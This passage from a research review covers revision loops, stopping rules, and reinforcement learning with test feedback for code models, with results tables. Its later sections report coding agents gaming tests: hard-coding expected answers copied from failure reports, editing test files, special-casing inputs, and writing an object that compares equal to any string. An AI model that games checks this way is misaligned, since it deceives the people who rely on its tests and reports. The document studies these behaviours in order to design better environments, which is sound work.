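For programs that are still failing, the question is when further rounds stop being worthwhile. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) ran five repair tools for up to ten rounds with three inexpensive models, on tasks that included writing code, writing tests and translating code. The table shows, for each round, the average percentage increase in the share of completed tasks over the previous round.

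| Tool | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Largest gain in rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat loop | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| CASCADE | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
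| LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The first three or four rounds produced most of the gain, though the basic chat loop was still improving in the fifth. The two OpenCodeInterpreter rows differ mainly in when the model first saw the tests. If the first prompt left them out, the first round of feedback gave the model information that the other version had from the start, which explains the 871% increase.

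Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the right limit on revision depends more on the tool and its feedback than on the model, since each tool's curve had a similar shape with all three models. They ran most configurations only once. They scored LDB with hidden tests after every round, but for the other tools they counted a task as complete when it met the tool's own checks. If a loop stops when those checks pass, the results will not show any damage that later revisions would have caused, and the completed tasks may include overfitted programs.

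A limit matters most when the feedback cannot lead to a solution. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes agents that repaired generated tests rather than programs. For 3 of 10 groups of scenarios, the repairs never settled on a working version. In the worst group, the system filed 113 consecutive reports, each after using all 16 allowed retries, without producing a test that could run. In another, a scenario kept failing until the system deleted the test case on the seventh retry.

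Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, try to calculate the limit for each model. They assume that the effectiveness of debugging falls exponentially with the number of attempts t:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. The number of attempts after which the model has lost θ percent of its effectiveness is

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

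rounded up to a whole number. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, λ was 0.47 on HumanEval, so it had lost half its effectiveness after two attempts and 80% after four. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with λ at 1.33, the same losses took one and two attempts. The curve fitted 14 of the 18 models well or very well. It fitted three poorly, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem too quickly for a fit.

This decay does not necessarily mean that a model gets worse at debugging over successive attempts, because the later attempts are mostly at harder problems, as in Jha's experiments.

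Adnan and Kuhn then used the calculated limit to decide when to clear the conversation and start again from the problem statement, with six attempts in total. Restarting after an 80% loss improved all nine models they tested. Llama 3.1 8B went from 72.6% to 81.7%, and Devstral from 94.5% to 95.1%, a gain of one problem. Restarting after a 50% loss helped some weak models more, but Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem. Adnan and Kuhn calculated the limits and tested them on the same 164 problems, and they did not compare their schedule with restarting at every attempt. Blind resampling did better than continued repair for several small models, so much of the gain may come from restarting at all rather than from when it happens.

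### Stopping rules and what they cost

The simplest rule is to stop when trustworthy visible tests pass. Gao and colleagues applied several stopping rules to 900 recorded runs of three revisions each, including runs in which the model had received old or misleading results.

| The loop accepts a program when | Runs with an accepted program (%) | Accepted programs that were wrong (%) | Runs with an accepted and correct program (%) | Average rounds |
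|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model declares it finished | 99.8 | 29.5 | 70.3 | 1.03 |
| The visible tests also pass | 79.7 | 2.4 | 77.8 | 1.55 |
| A separate set of tests also passes instead | 77.8 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 1.56 |

Requiring the visible tests to pass took about half a round more per run and prevented most of the wrong submissions, but it left a fifth of the runs without an accepted program. The zero in the last row makes the rule look better than it is, because the separate tests came from the same source as the hidden tests used to judge correctness.

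A scaffold can also save the last version that passed and return to it if a later edit makes things worse. Gao and colleagues tested a package of such safeguards in live runs. Without them, the model broke 13 of 135 correct programs, and with them it broke none. The damage they prevented occurred in only three tasks, so the benefit could be chance. But the safeguards also lowered the number of repairs among programs that started out wrong, from 100 to 93. Runs that ended with an accepted, correct program fell from 219 to 211 of 270. On 24 repository bugs, the agents finished too few tasks with or without the safeguards to show whether the safeguards helped.

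For failing programs, the results support a limit of three or four rounds followed by a fresh start. This limit loses the occasional late repair, like those in the fourth and fifth rounds of the basic chat loop, and an agent that restarts in a repository may have to find the relevant files again. A detector for repeated commands is a safeguard with smaller drawbacks. Mehta flagged any run in which the same three commands recurred in sequence at least three times. This caught every task on which Gemini never submitted, with no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5. It doesn't catch agents that promptly submit a wrong patch.

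An agent should also be able to finish without changing anything. It might then give up on real bugs, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens. When Wang-Lin and colleagues altered Qwen's internal activations to make it less likely to see bugs, the model stopped editing, so it broke no correct programs but also fixed none of the wrong ones.

Revealing the missing libraries in the Angular experiment requires checking the delivered library through a demo that the agent did not write, whatever the limit on revision rounds. The researchers' own demos for the six runs without tests each took 1,240 to 3,392 lines of code, because every library had a different design. Such demos can also be faulty. One supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and when the researchers removed it, the library's score fell from 170 to 148.

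## Training a model with test feedback inside the episode

A stopping rule limits the damage from bad revisions but doesn't make the model better at revising. Reinforcement learning can change how the model revises if the training episodes contain failure messages. In the simplest kind of training, the model writes one program, the tests score it, and the model never sees the test output. If the model writes several programs in an episode and reads the test output between them, its score also depends on how well it uses that output.

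### The episode as a decision process

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, describe such an episode as a decision process. The state before program t consists of the task x and all earlier programs y, each with its feedback o:

sₜ = (x, y₁, o₁, …, yₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The action is the next program, yₜ. The episode ends when a program passes the tests or the model reaches the limit on rounds. With a limit of one round, this is ordinary training on single programs.

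The designer then decides which programs earn a reward. In the median task, which has two visible and two hidden tests, the first program fails a visible test. In the second round, the model either sorts the list or special-cases `[3, 1, 2]`. Either revision passes the visible tests, so the episode ends. The table shows the reward under three schemes.

| Program | Tests passed (of 4) | Last program only, all tests | Every program, all tests | Every program, share of tests |
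|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 1 | – | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sorting program | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Special-casing program | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

If only the last program is rewarded, the reward applies to the whole episode, so a weak first program can share the credit for a later success. Rewarding every program scores each one separately. Neither method distinguishes the two revisions here, because both fail a hidden test. Rewarding the share of tests passed does distinguish them, but it also gives special-casing a higher reward than leaving the first program unchanged.

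### RLEF

Later work builds on reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF). *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used this method to train the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 12,700 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests collection. The model could submit up to three programs per problem. If a program failed the visible tests, the next prompt contained the failing input with the expected and actual output, or the error trace. Contest problems have few visible tests, and the median in the evaluation sets was one.

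When the episode ended, the model received a reward of 1 if its last program passed all visible and hidden tests and −1 otherwise. A response without valid code received a penalty of 0.2, and a further penalty kept the model close to its starting version. Gehring and colleagues used separate hidden tests partly because a model could otherwise earn the reward by copying expected outputs from the failure messages into its next program.

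The table gives the percentage of 165 test problems solved with three programs per problem, either as independent samples or as one episode with feedback.

| Model | Training | Independent programs | Episode with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B | Single programs | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 8B | Episodes with feedback | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B | None | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B | Single programs | 27.3 | 32.9 |
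| 70B | Episodes with feedback | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback helped about as little as it did in the comparisons with blind resampling. After training on episodes, feedback clearly beat independent samples for both models. The 70B result appears as 38.0% instead of 40.1% in parts of the paper's text, but the conclusion holds with either figure. The 8B model gained 4.4 points, or about seven problems, over untrained independent sampling.

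The advantage shrank with a larger budget of 100 programs per problem and ten submissions, where training raised the 70B model's score only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the model's programs less varied, which matters more when many are generated.

### Whether the trained model reads the feedback

Training could also have improved the scores by making the model's three programs more varied, regardless of the content of the feedback. Gehring and colleagues tested this by giving the trained models feedback from a wrong solution to a different problem. The episode still ended when a program passed the real visible tests, so the models kept the correct stopping signal.

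With this random feedback, the models repaired far fewer errors. Their chance of solving a problem in one episode fell, and the drop grew with the number of rounds. Their chance of solving it at least once in ten episodes fell only slightly. The models therefore used the messages, but they could also reach many solutions by trying different programs. The control may exaggerate the value of the messages, because a misleading error report can do more harm than an uninformative one.

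Training also reduced the anchoring that Verma found in small models. The untrained Llama models often returned the same program despite the reported error, while the trained ones made larger changes.

In a second control, Gehring and colleagues removed the feedback messages during training. The 8B model always wrote three programs, with only a request to try again between them. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, hardly more than the untrained model, compared with 16.0% after full training. But the episode also no longer stopped at a passing program, so the model could replace a correct program with a wrong one, which may explain part of the 5.1-point difference.

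The researchers collected 313,639 successful episodes from the 70B model and trained both models to imitate the final programs, but scores on the test problems did not rise. A separate repair model, trained to turn wrong programs into correct ones, raised the 8B model's score to 12.6% when paired with a model trained on single programs.

The skill carried over to easier benchmarks. The 70B model's score with feedback rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+.

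### Later rewards for single rounds

Gehring and colleagues assigned credit across a whole episode, which requires a second model to estimate how well the episode will end. In *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can write the correct program next from any point in the episode, however bad its earlier programs were. Training therefore doesn't need to credit early programs for making later ones possible, and can treat each round as a separate problem. Their method, μCode, trains a program writer together with a verifier, a model that scores each new program. They report significant improvements over earlier methods.

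The assumption is reasonable for short functions, which the model rewrites in full each time. However, it means only that a correct next program is possible from every state, and one may be more likely from some states than others. In Verma's experiments, a bad program in the prompt made the next one worse. The assumption is even weaker in a repository, where an early edit or a wrong diagnosis can affect many later steps.

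According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the agent in ReVeal, another successor, writes its own tests and receives a reward for each round. On repositories, the special training in *FC-SWE* likewise made feedback more useful than a fresh attempt, but only by two points.

### Partial passes and easy tests

Rewarding only the last program in an episode often gives every attempt at a task the same score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, reinforces attempts that score above the average of a group of attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a pass-or-fail reward and up to four programs per episode, this happened in 60 to 70% of the groups.

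Partial credit for passing some of the tests gives more groups a usable signal, but it can reward the wrong thing. Suppose four programs meant to compute a median are run on ten tests. Every program passes three easy tests, six tests require sorting, and one requires averaging the two middle numbers. One program doesn't sort, two sort but don't average, and one is correct. The table shows how far each program's reward is above or below the group average.

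| Program | Tests passed (of 10) | All-or-nothing reward | Share of tests passed | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not sort | 3 | −0.25 | −0.475 | −0.55 |
| Sorts only (two programs) | 9 | −0.25 | +0.125 | −0.08 |
| Correct | 10 | +0.75 | +0.225 | +0.70 |

When the reward is the share of tests passed, training reinforces the two incomplete programs, and the correct one does only slightly better. This happens because the many tests for sorting outweigh the single test for averaging. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias, and real test suites are prone to it. For 53% of the problems in their training collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy for the model before training, meaning that over 80% of its programs passed each one.

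Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

wⱼ = e^(−αρⱼ) / (N̂(ρⱼ) + δ)

Here ρⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, and N̂(ρⱼ) is an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate. The numerator gives harder tests more weight, and α sets how much more. The denominator keeps large groups of similar tests from dominating, and the small constant δ keeps the weight finite. The last column of the example uses α = 1, ignores δ and counts only tests with identical pass rates as similar. With these weights, incomplete programs fall slightly below average.

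VeRPO adds a reward for the last program and reduces that reward with each extra round. The next table compares reward designs by the percentage of problems Qwen3-8B solves after training with each one. Training and evaluation both used several rounds per episode.

| Reward | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last program, pass or fail | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Last program, less for each extra round | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
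| Every program, share of tests passed | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Every program, harder tests count more | 41.55 | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| Every program, corrected weights | 45.18 | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| Corrected weights plus last program (VeRPO) | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

Rewarding the plain share of tests passed did worse than a pass-or-fail reward on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces and about the same on BigCodeBench-Hard. VeRPO did best on all three, but it beat the pass-or-fail reward by only two to three points on LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench-Hard, and the results are reported without error ranges. Using an external reward model, which scores programs by judging their code, made training with several rounds collapse.

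The first row also extends the RLEF result to another model and training algorithm. Over several rounds, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 22.73% of the Codeforces problems, and training with a pass-or-fail reward raised that to 31.61%.

Unlike RLEF, the method Wang and colleagues describe uses a single test suite for both feedback and reward, with no separate hidden tests. If the evaluation worked the same way, these scores include the benefit of oracle feedback. The increase in the untrained model's score on the full BigCodeBench, from 35.85% with one program to 58.32% with several rounds, suggests that they do.

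### Learning from the text of the message

In all these methods, the failure message changes the weights only indirectly, through the reward for what the model writes next. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the message itself as the training signal. Distillation normally trains a model to match the predictions of a stronger one, but in SDPO the teacher is the same model with more information in its prompt.

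The model writes one program, and the environment runs it. The researchers then show the model the task with the feedback f and compute how likely it now finds each piece of the program it has already written. Pieces that have become less likely probably contributed to the failure. Training moves the model, without the feedback, towards the predictions it makes with it:

loss = Σₜ KL( π( · | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π( · | x, f, y₍<ₜ₎) )

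Here y₍<ₜ₎ is the program up to position t. KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are, and training holds the second set fixed. In one example, the task is to list all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. When feedback not to include n is added to the prompt, the model's predictions change mainly at the end of the range. GRPO would instead penalize every part of the program equally.

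The environment's messages follow the style of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. After a crash, the message contains the error, the line where it happened and the last input. If the first median program received an empty list, a message in this format would be:

```
Runtime Error
IndexError: list index out of range
Line 2 in median (Solution.py)

Last Executed Input
[]
```

Wrong answers and memory errors have their own formats.

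On 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with about a quarter as many programs. However, the training tests were a random half of the tests used for the final score, and the paper describes splitting the tests but not the problems, so the model appears to have trained on the problems it was scored on. This affects both SDPO and GRPO, so comparing them is still informative, but the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without such training, is unfair.

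The researchers also varied what the teacher saw. The table gives accuracy after 60 training steps. A solution here is a correct program that the model wrote for the same problem in another attempt.

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training (%) | Model after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Solution | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Test output and solution | 42.5 | 48.3 |
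| Test output, solution and failed program | 39.3 | 44.5 |

Test output alone gave no clear advantage over GRPO, which reached 41.2% after 80 steps. The large gain came only with both test output and solutions. Adding the failed program to the prompt lowered the score and raised the share of cases in which the teacher reproduced the same test result from 10.1% to 30.0%. The same anchoring appeared in repair prompts.

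SDPO can also learn from a problem that the model has never solved, because failed attempts still produce error messages. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine very hard problems, updating the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for blind resampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. They selected only problems that at least one of the three methods could solve.

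SDPO depends on how well the model interprets feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Hübotter and colleagues warn that misleading feedback could prevent learning.

### ExecCritic's repair reward

Tao and colleagues trained ExecCritic's Repair agent on repository issues that the untrained model solved on the first attempt less than 40% of the time. Training used the same revision loop as evaluation, but with one official fail-to-pass test per issue instead of the generated test. The final patch received one of five rewards.

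| Final patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Missing or invalid, for example because it changes a test | 0 |
| Fails the training test | 0.1 |
| Passes the training test but fails the full official tests | 0.2 |
| Passes both after revision | 1.0 |
| Passes both at the first attempt | 1.5 |

The extra 0.5 for a first-attempt solution is meant to stop the model from waiting for feedback before it does careful work. The incentive is easy to calculate if the small rewards for failure are ignored. Let p be the probability that the first patch is correct, r the probability that revision repairs a wrong one, and a the reward for a correct first patch. The expected reward is

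ap + (1 − p)r

so each increase in p is worth a − r times as much reward. Suppose revision succeeds 90% of the time. With a = 1, improving the first patch is worth only 0.1 per unit of p, because feedback would probably have fixed it anyway. With a = 1.5, it is worth 0.6. Without a bonus, the better a model becomes at revising, the less it gains from a good first attempt.

The researchers compared the full reward with two alternatives on SWE-bench Verified. All three trained agents received feedback from the same generated tests during evaluation.

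| Training | First patch correct (%) | Final patch correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback in the episode | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Feedback, no bonus | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| Feedback and bonus | 68.3 | 72.6 |

The agent's first patches scored 2.3 points lower after training with feedback but no bonus than after training without feedback, and adding the bonus recovered most of that loss. Deferral would produce this pattern, though the differences amount to about ten of 500 tasks. The figures average three evaluation runs, which do not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

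Training with feedback in the episode, along with the bonus, raised the final rate by 2.3 points over training without feedback. This gain is much smaller than those in RLEF, but the agent was already strong and the feedback at evaluation came from imperfect tests.

RLEF's reward has no bonus for early success, so it should carry the same risk, but its results are inconsistent. The 8B model's score with independent programs fell from 11.6% to 9.5% on the test problems but rose from 9.4% to 16.2% on the 117 validation problems. The 70B model's score rose on the test problems and stayed level on the validation problems. VeRPO discourages delay by lowering the reward with each extra round. In SDPO, the model never writes a second program during training, so it cannot learn to wait for one.

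### Training to pass only the visible tests

These studies mainly report success rates rather than overfitting rates before and after training, so any evidence that training encourages fitting the visible tests is indirect. The incentive depends on the reward rules. In RLEF, a program that special-cases the visible tests ends the episode with a reward of −1, the same as a program that fails everything, and the model loses its remaining rounds, so training gives it no reason to special-case. When one suite supplies both feedback and reward, as in the description of VeRPO, copying the expected outputs can earn full reward. A large suite makes that harder, particularly if the feedback message shows only some of the failures.

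ExecCritic's reward falls between these two. An attempt earns 0.1 if it fails the training test, 0.2 if it passes only that test, and 1.0 for a complete repair. On an issue that none of the eight attempts in a group solves, seven might earn 0.1 and one 0.2. The 0.2 is 0.0875 above the group's average, so training reinforces that attempt. GRPO by default also divides by the spread of the rewards in the group, which would make the reinforcement as strong as if that attempt had solved the issue and the other seven had scored 0. Passing the test is often real progress, because it is an official test for the reported bug. But training would also reinforce a patch that merely special-cases the test, and hiding the test code makes such a patch harder to write without ruling it out.

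If the training test is wrong, a correct patch can also earn a low reward. Tao and colleagues repeated the training with generated tests instead of official ones. A correct patch that the generated test rejected earned 0.1, while a wrong patch that passed it earned 0.2. The agent trained on generated tests got 67.6% of its first patches and 70.9% of its final patches right, compared with 68.3% and 72.6% after training on official tests. Both agents used the same generated tests at evaluation, so the 1.7-point difference in final patches comes from training. That difference is much smaller than the 8.0-point gain from using better tests at evaluation.

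## How much failure detail a training environment should reveal

The training reward determines whether special-casing a test increases reward, but a policy can do so only if it has enough information about that test. A designer therefore also has to choose what the policy sees after a failed run. More detail makes a fault easier to find but also gives the policy more information to copy into a special case.

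### Seven levels of detail

The table shows what an environment could return for the first median program, which fails `test_three` on `[3, 1, 2]` and passes `test_one` on `[5]`.

| Level | Message | What it helps the policy repair | Shortcut it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | Only what the policy's own checks reveal | None through the message |
| Pass or fail | Failed | Little, but it separates programs that need work from those that don't | Guessing until the verdict changes |
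| Count | 1 of 2 tests passed | Edits that break something, because the count drops | Keeping any edit that raises the count |
| Names of failing tests | `test_three` failed | A missing behaviour, if the name describes it | Working only on the behaviours named |
| Error trace without values | `AssertionError`, line 4 | Crashes, because the trace gives the faulty line | Catching the error and returning a placeholder |
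| Input, expected and actual output | `median([3, 1, 2])` returned 1, expected 2 | Wrong rules and unclear task descriptions | Special-casing that input |
| The test's source | Both test functions | Missing names, formats and conventions | Special-casing every input, or exploiting the way the test compares values |

To special-case `[3, 1, 2]`, the policy needs both the input and the expected answer. If the message gives only the returned value, 1, and the expected value, 2, the policy has no input to write the exception for. Returning 2 for every list would fix `test_three` and break `test_one`. If the message gives only the input and the wrong result, the policy has to work out the right answer from the definition of the median. It could still write the exception, but a policy that can work out the answer can probably also correct the rule.

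Withholding the expected answer prevents copying best when the answer is hard to derive from the task, but the policy may also need the answer most on those tasks. For example, if a task doesn't say what to return for an empty list, the policy can only learn that it should return `None` by seeing the expected value.

An environment can also reveal more failure detail than its designer intended. An ordinary pytest failure prints the call, the returned value and the expected value, which is all the information a model needs to special-case the test. Trimming the message doesn't prevent this if the task description includes the same test as an example.

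Revealing less detail does not rule out shortcuts. The agents in *Building to the Test* saw only test names and verdicts, yet in seven of 12 runs their demos bypassed the library they were supposed to deliver. With enough submissions, a policy can infer a hidden test from the rewards alone, for instance by submitting programs that return different constants. A policy that can edit the test files can pass them without any failure message, so the environments in *Maco-RL* (2026) isolate protected test files and restore them to keep edits from affecting the score.

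### What published environments return

Many repository environments show the agent no output from the tests that determine the reward. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the usual design gives the agent a repository at an old commit and an issue description, then runs hidden tests on the final state. The agent learns about failures only from tests it finds or writes itself. Such an environment can still reveal the developers' fix by accident if the repository keeps its later history. In the *Maco-RL* experiments, a model used `git show` to look up the fix for a Django task.

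Environments that let the policy try again usually return more detail about failures. RLEF, for example, includes the expected and actual output. *FC-SWE* resets the repository after a failed attempt and puts the old patch and up to 6,000 characters of test output into the next prompt, with crashes and failed assertions first. The template in *MURPHY* (2025) lists how many tests passed and failed and shows the program's own output on the failed cases.

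Some environments summarize the failure. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code for graphics processors, reports mismatched array shapes, the largest and average numerical error, or the failing inputs where possible. From an average error, the policy can learn how far off it is without getting values to copy. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses written criticism that identifies errors and suggests repairs but may not reveal the correct answer. In its comparison of feedback types, *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses a one-line message in the style of programming contests, such as "Wrong Answer at testcase 1 (Score: 0/100)", and a control message stating only that the last program may or may not pass.

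### Raw logs and structured reports in security repairs

The case for revealing more failure detail is strongest if the detail helps the policy repair more programs. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared several forms of failure message on 31 short Python tasks. Each program had to work correctly and resist an attack, such as a file name crafted to reach outside the permitted folder. The hidden tests checked the same requirements as the visible tests but used different kinds of input and attack.

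Four Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 465 first programs from the task descriptions alone. Each feedback condition then started from those same programs and allowed up to two revisions. In the raw condition, the model received the logs of every failed visible test. In the structured condition, it received at most two failures, with security failures first, each with a description of the property the test checks and the end of the test's output.

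Of the 465 programs, 252 failed a visible test and went through revision. After revision with raw logs, 83 programs that had failed the hidden tests passed them, and three that had passed now failed. With structured reports, 80 went from failing to passing and none went the other way. The two conditions led to the same result on 453 programs, and each did better on six of the other 12. Liang and colleagues conclude that receiving failure feedback mattered but its form made no reliable difference.

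A third form of the message reported a single failure chosen at random. On the 11 tasks where all three forms can be compared for two models, each model had the same success rate with every form, 78.2% for one and 94.5% for the other. Few of the programs written for those tasks failed a visible test, so the choice of form had little chance to affect the results.

Structured reports could even do harm by steering the model. In one path-handling task, the model produced a working, secure program after one revision based on raw logs. When it instead received a structured report that put the security failure first, its program was secure after two revisions but could no longer delete files in nested folders.

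These results are less informative about the lower levels in the table. Every form of message contained real test output, so the study did not compare detailed failures with a bare verdict. It also had no blind resampling or placebo condition, so some of the roughly 80 repairs may have come from the extra attempts. With only 31 tasks, none of the differences between conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

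In a separate condition, which is the most detailed level, the models received all the visible tests before they wrote anything. The table shows how many programs passed every visible test.

| Condition | Passed the visible tests (of 465) | Of these, failed the hidden tests | Overfitting rate (%) | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 213 | 12 | 5.6 | 201 |
| All visible tests in the first prompt | 389 | 73 | 18.8 | 316 |
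| Raw logs after a failure | 360 | 49 | 13.6 | 311 |
| Structured reports after a failure | 360 | 50 | 13.9 | 310 |

Showing the tests first and showing failures afterwards produced nearly the same number of programs that passed both suites, but showing the tests first let through about 24 more wrong programs. The feedback conditions had more attempts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two kinds of detail. The last column rises by about 110, although the net number of repairs was 80, because some first programs had passed the hidden tests but failed a visible one.

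Seeing the visible tests first raised success on hidden tests by an average of 19.3 points across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but lowered it in two of them. In one of those two, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.1% to 81.8%. All 55 programs it wrote with the tests in view passed them, so no failure message appeared, but ten of the programs failed the hidden tests.

The form of feedback seems to matter more when it changes how much the model learns about a failure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) found this in robot control, where success on held-out tasks was 52% with reports organized by skill, such as grasping, 36% with reports for each movement, and 25% with one report for the whole episode. A single report per episode may not show which step went wrong, whereas Liang and colleagues' messages all quoted the output of failed tests.

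### A failure report that printed the answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a failure report includes the expected answer. Coding agents worked unattended for up to an hour, or 30 experiments, on a program that finds which Quran verses appear in an error-filled speech transcript and divides the transcript by verse. After each change, the agent ran a scoring script and kept the change if the score improved. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

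In the first study, the script printed the correct verse numbers for every transcript the program got wrong. The agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they could test against. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after 12 or 13 experiments in each run and hard-coded no verse numbers. Codex with GPT-5.5 ran 16 to 30 experiments, and its three final programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers. These counts come from a simple search for six-digit numbers, so they may include a few legitimate constants. One of the programs included a lookup that matched a single garbled transcript to its answer.

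In the second study, the researchers removed the correct verse numbers from the report and scored the final programs on 107 recordings that the agents never saw. The table gives the scores of the three runs in each condition.

| Failure report | Agent | Score on the recordings used for development | Score on held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the expected verses | Claude Code | 0.088, 0.085, 0.062 | – |
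| Prints the expected verses | Codex | 0.006, 0.010, 0.005 | – |
| Omits the expected verses | Claude Code | 0.044, 0.098, 0.066 | 0.080, 0.153, 0.131 |
| Omits the expected verses | Codex | 0.008, 0.045, 0.008 | 0.087, 0.588, 0.079 |

In the second study, the report no longer contained answers for Codex to copy, and its programs had no hard-coded verse numbers. Two of its runs still reached 0.008 on the development recordings but scored about ten times worse on the held-out ones. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe this as harmless over-tuning, because Codex's programs were also slightly better than Claude's at finding and dividing verses in the held-out recordings. The score of 0.588 comes almost entirely from one recording that was not a recitation, which the program should have rejected. The held-out set has only two such recordings, so one mistake adds 0.5.

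Comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of the printed answers, because the researchers also added the held-out set, told the agents about it, and separated the runs so that agents could not read each other's work. Knowing that memorized answers would not count may alone have discouraged Codex from writing them. The researchers say that separating these causes would require changing one at a time. The first study also has no held-out score, so it is unknown whether the programs with hard-coded answers were worse on new recordings or only contained useless extra code.

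One proposed rule lets a failure report repeat the inputs and the program's own outputs but never the correct answers. For a program that computes a median, the message would be "`median([3, 1, 2])` returned 1". The rule had no obvious downside in this task, since the best agent-written program scored 0.079 on held-out recordings against 0.760 for the hand-built system it replaced. But an agent can check a verse against the text of the Quran, and many coding tasks have no such reference for the right answer.

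### Hiding generated tests on SWE-bench

When an agent has no such reference, hiding the test can also lead to fewer correct programs. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench issues with their revision loop, which used a model-written test as the visible test. In the normal version of the loop, the model saw the test's code and extra information, such as the line of code that seemed faulty and the relevant line of the issue. In a second version, it saw the extra information but only whether the test passed or failed. In a third, it saw only whether the test passed or failed.

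The table shows how many patches failed the generated test at first and passed it after revision, out of 220 failed patches for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 273 for GPT-4o.

| What the model saw | Claude: passed the generated test | Claude: also resolved the issue | GPT-4o: passed the generated test | GPT-4o: also resolved the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and extra information | 22 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
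| Pass or fail and extra information | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
| Pass or fail only | 14 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

With less detail, fewer patches passed the generated test and fewer were correct. For the two models together, the normal loop produced 44 passing patches, of which 27 were wrong (61%). With only a pass or fail result, it produced 30, of which 19 were wrong (63%). This overfitting rate ranged from 57% to 72% across the six individual cases, with no clear trend. Differences of two or three patches between conditions could easily be chance.

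Hiding the test thus reduced the numbers of wrong and correct patches that passed in about equal proportion, so a pass was no more reliable. If the generated test had also supplied a training reward, hiding its code would have reduced the number of wrong patches rewarded from 27 to 19, but about three out of five rewarded patches would still have been wrong.

### Tests that contradict the task

The wrong patches in Ahmed and colleagues' study may be honest mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that ambiguity by using tasks that cannot be passed honestly. It takes problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and uses a model to change the tests so that they contradict the description. A one-off change alters one expected value, for example to `median([5]) == 6`. A conflicting change adds a second test that contradicts the first, such as `median([3,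 1, 2]) == 3` beside `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`. The prompt told the tested models to follow the description, not to edit the tests, and to stop if the tests were wrong. Every pass therefore violates the instructions, so the pass rate on these tasks is the cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the 349 conflicting SWE-bench tasks with full access to the test files, and 76% on the one-off version. Most passes by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder came from editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including special-casing the tested input and counting calls so that the same input gave a different answer the second time. In one Django task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects compare as equal to any string. Writing that class requires knowing how the test compares values, which the test's source shows but a pass/fail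 result alone does not.

The researchers then varied the access to the tests on SWE-bench:

- Hiding the test files reduced cheating to near zero but also lowered the models' success on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks.
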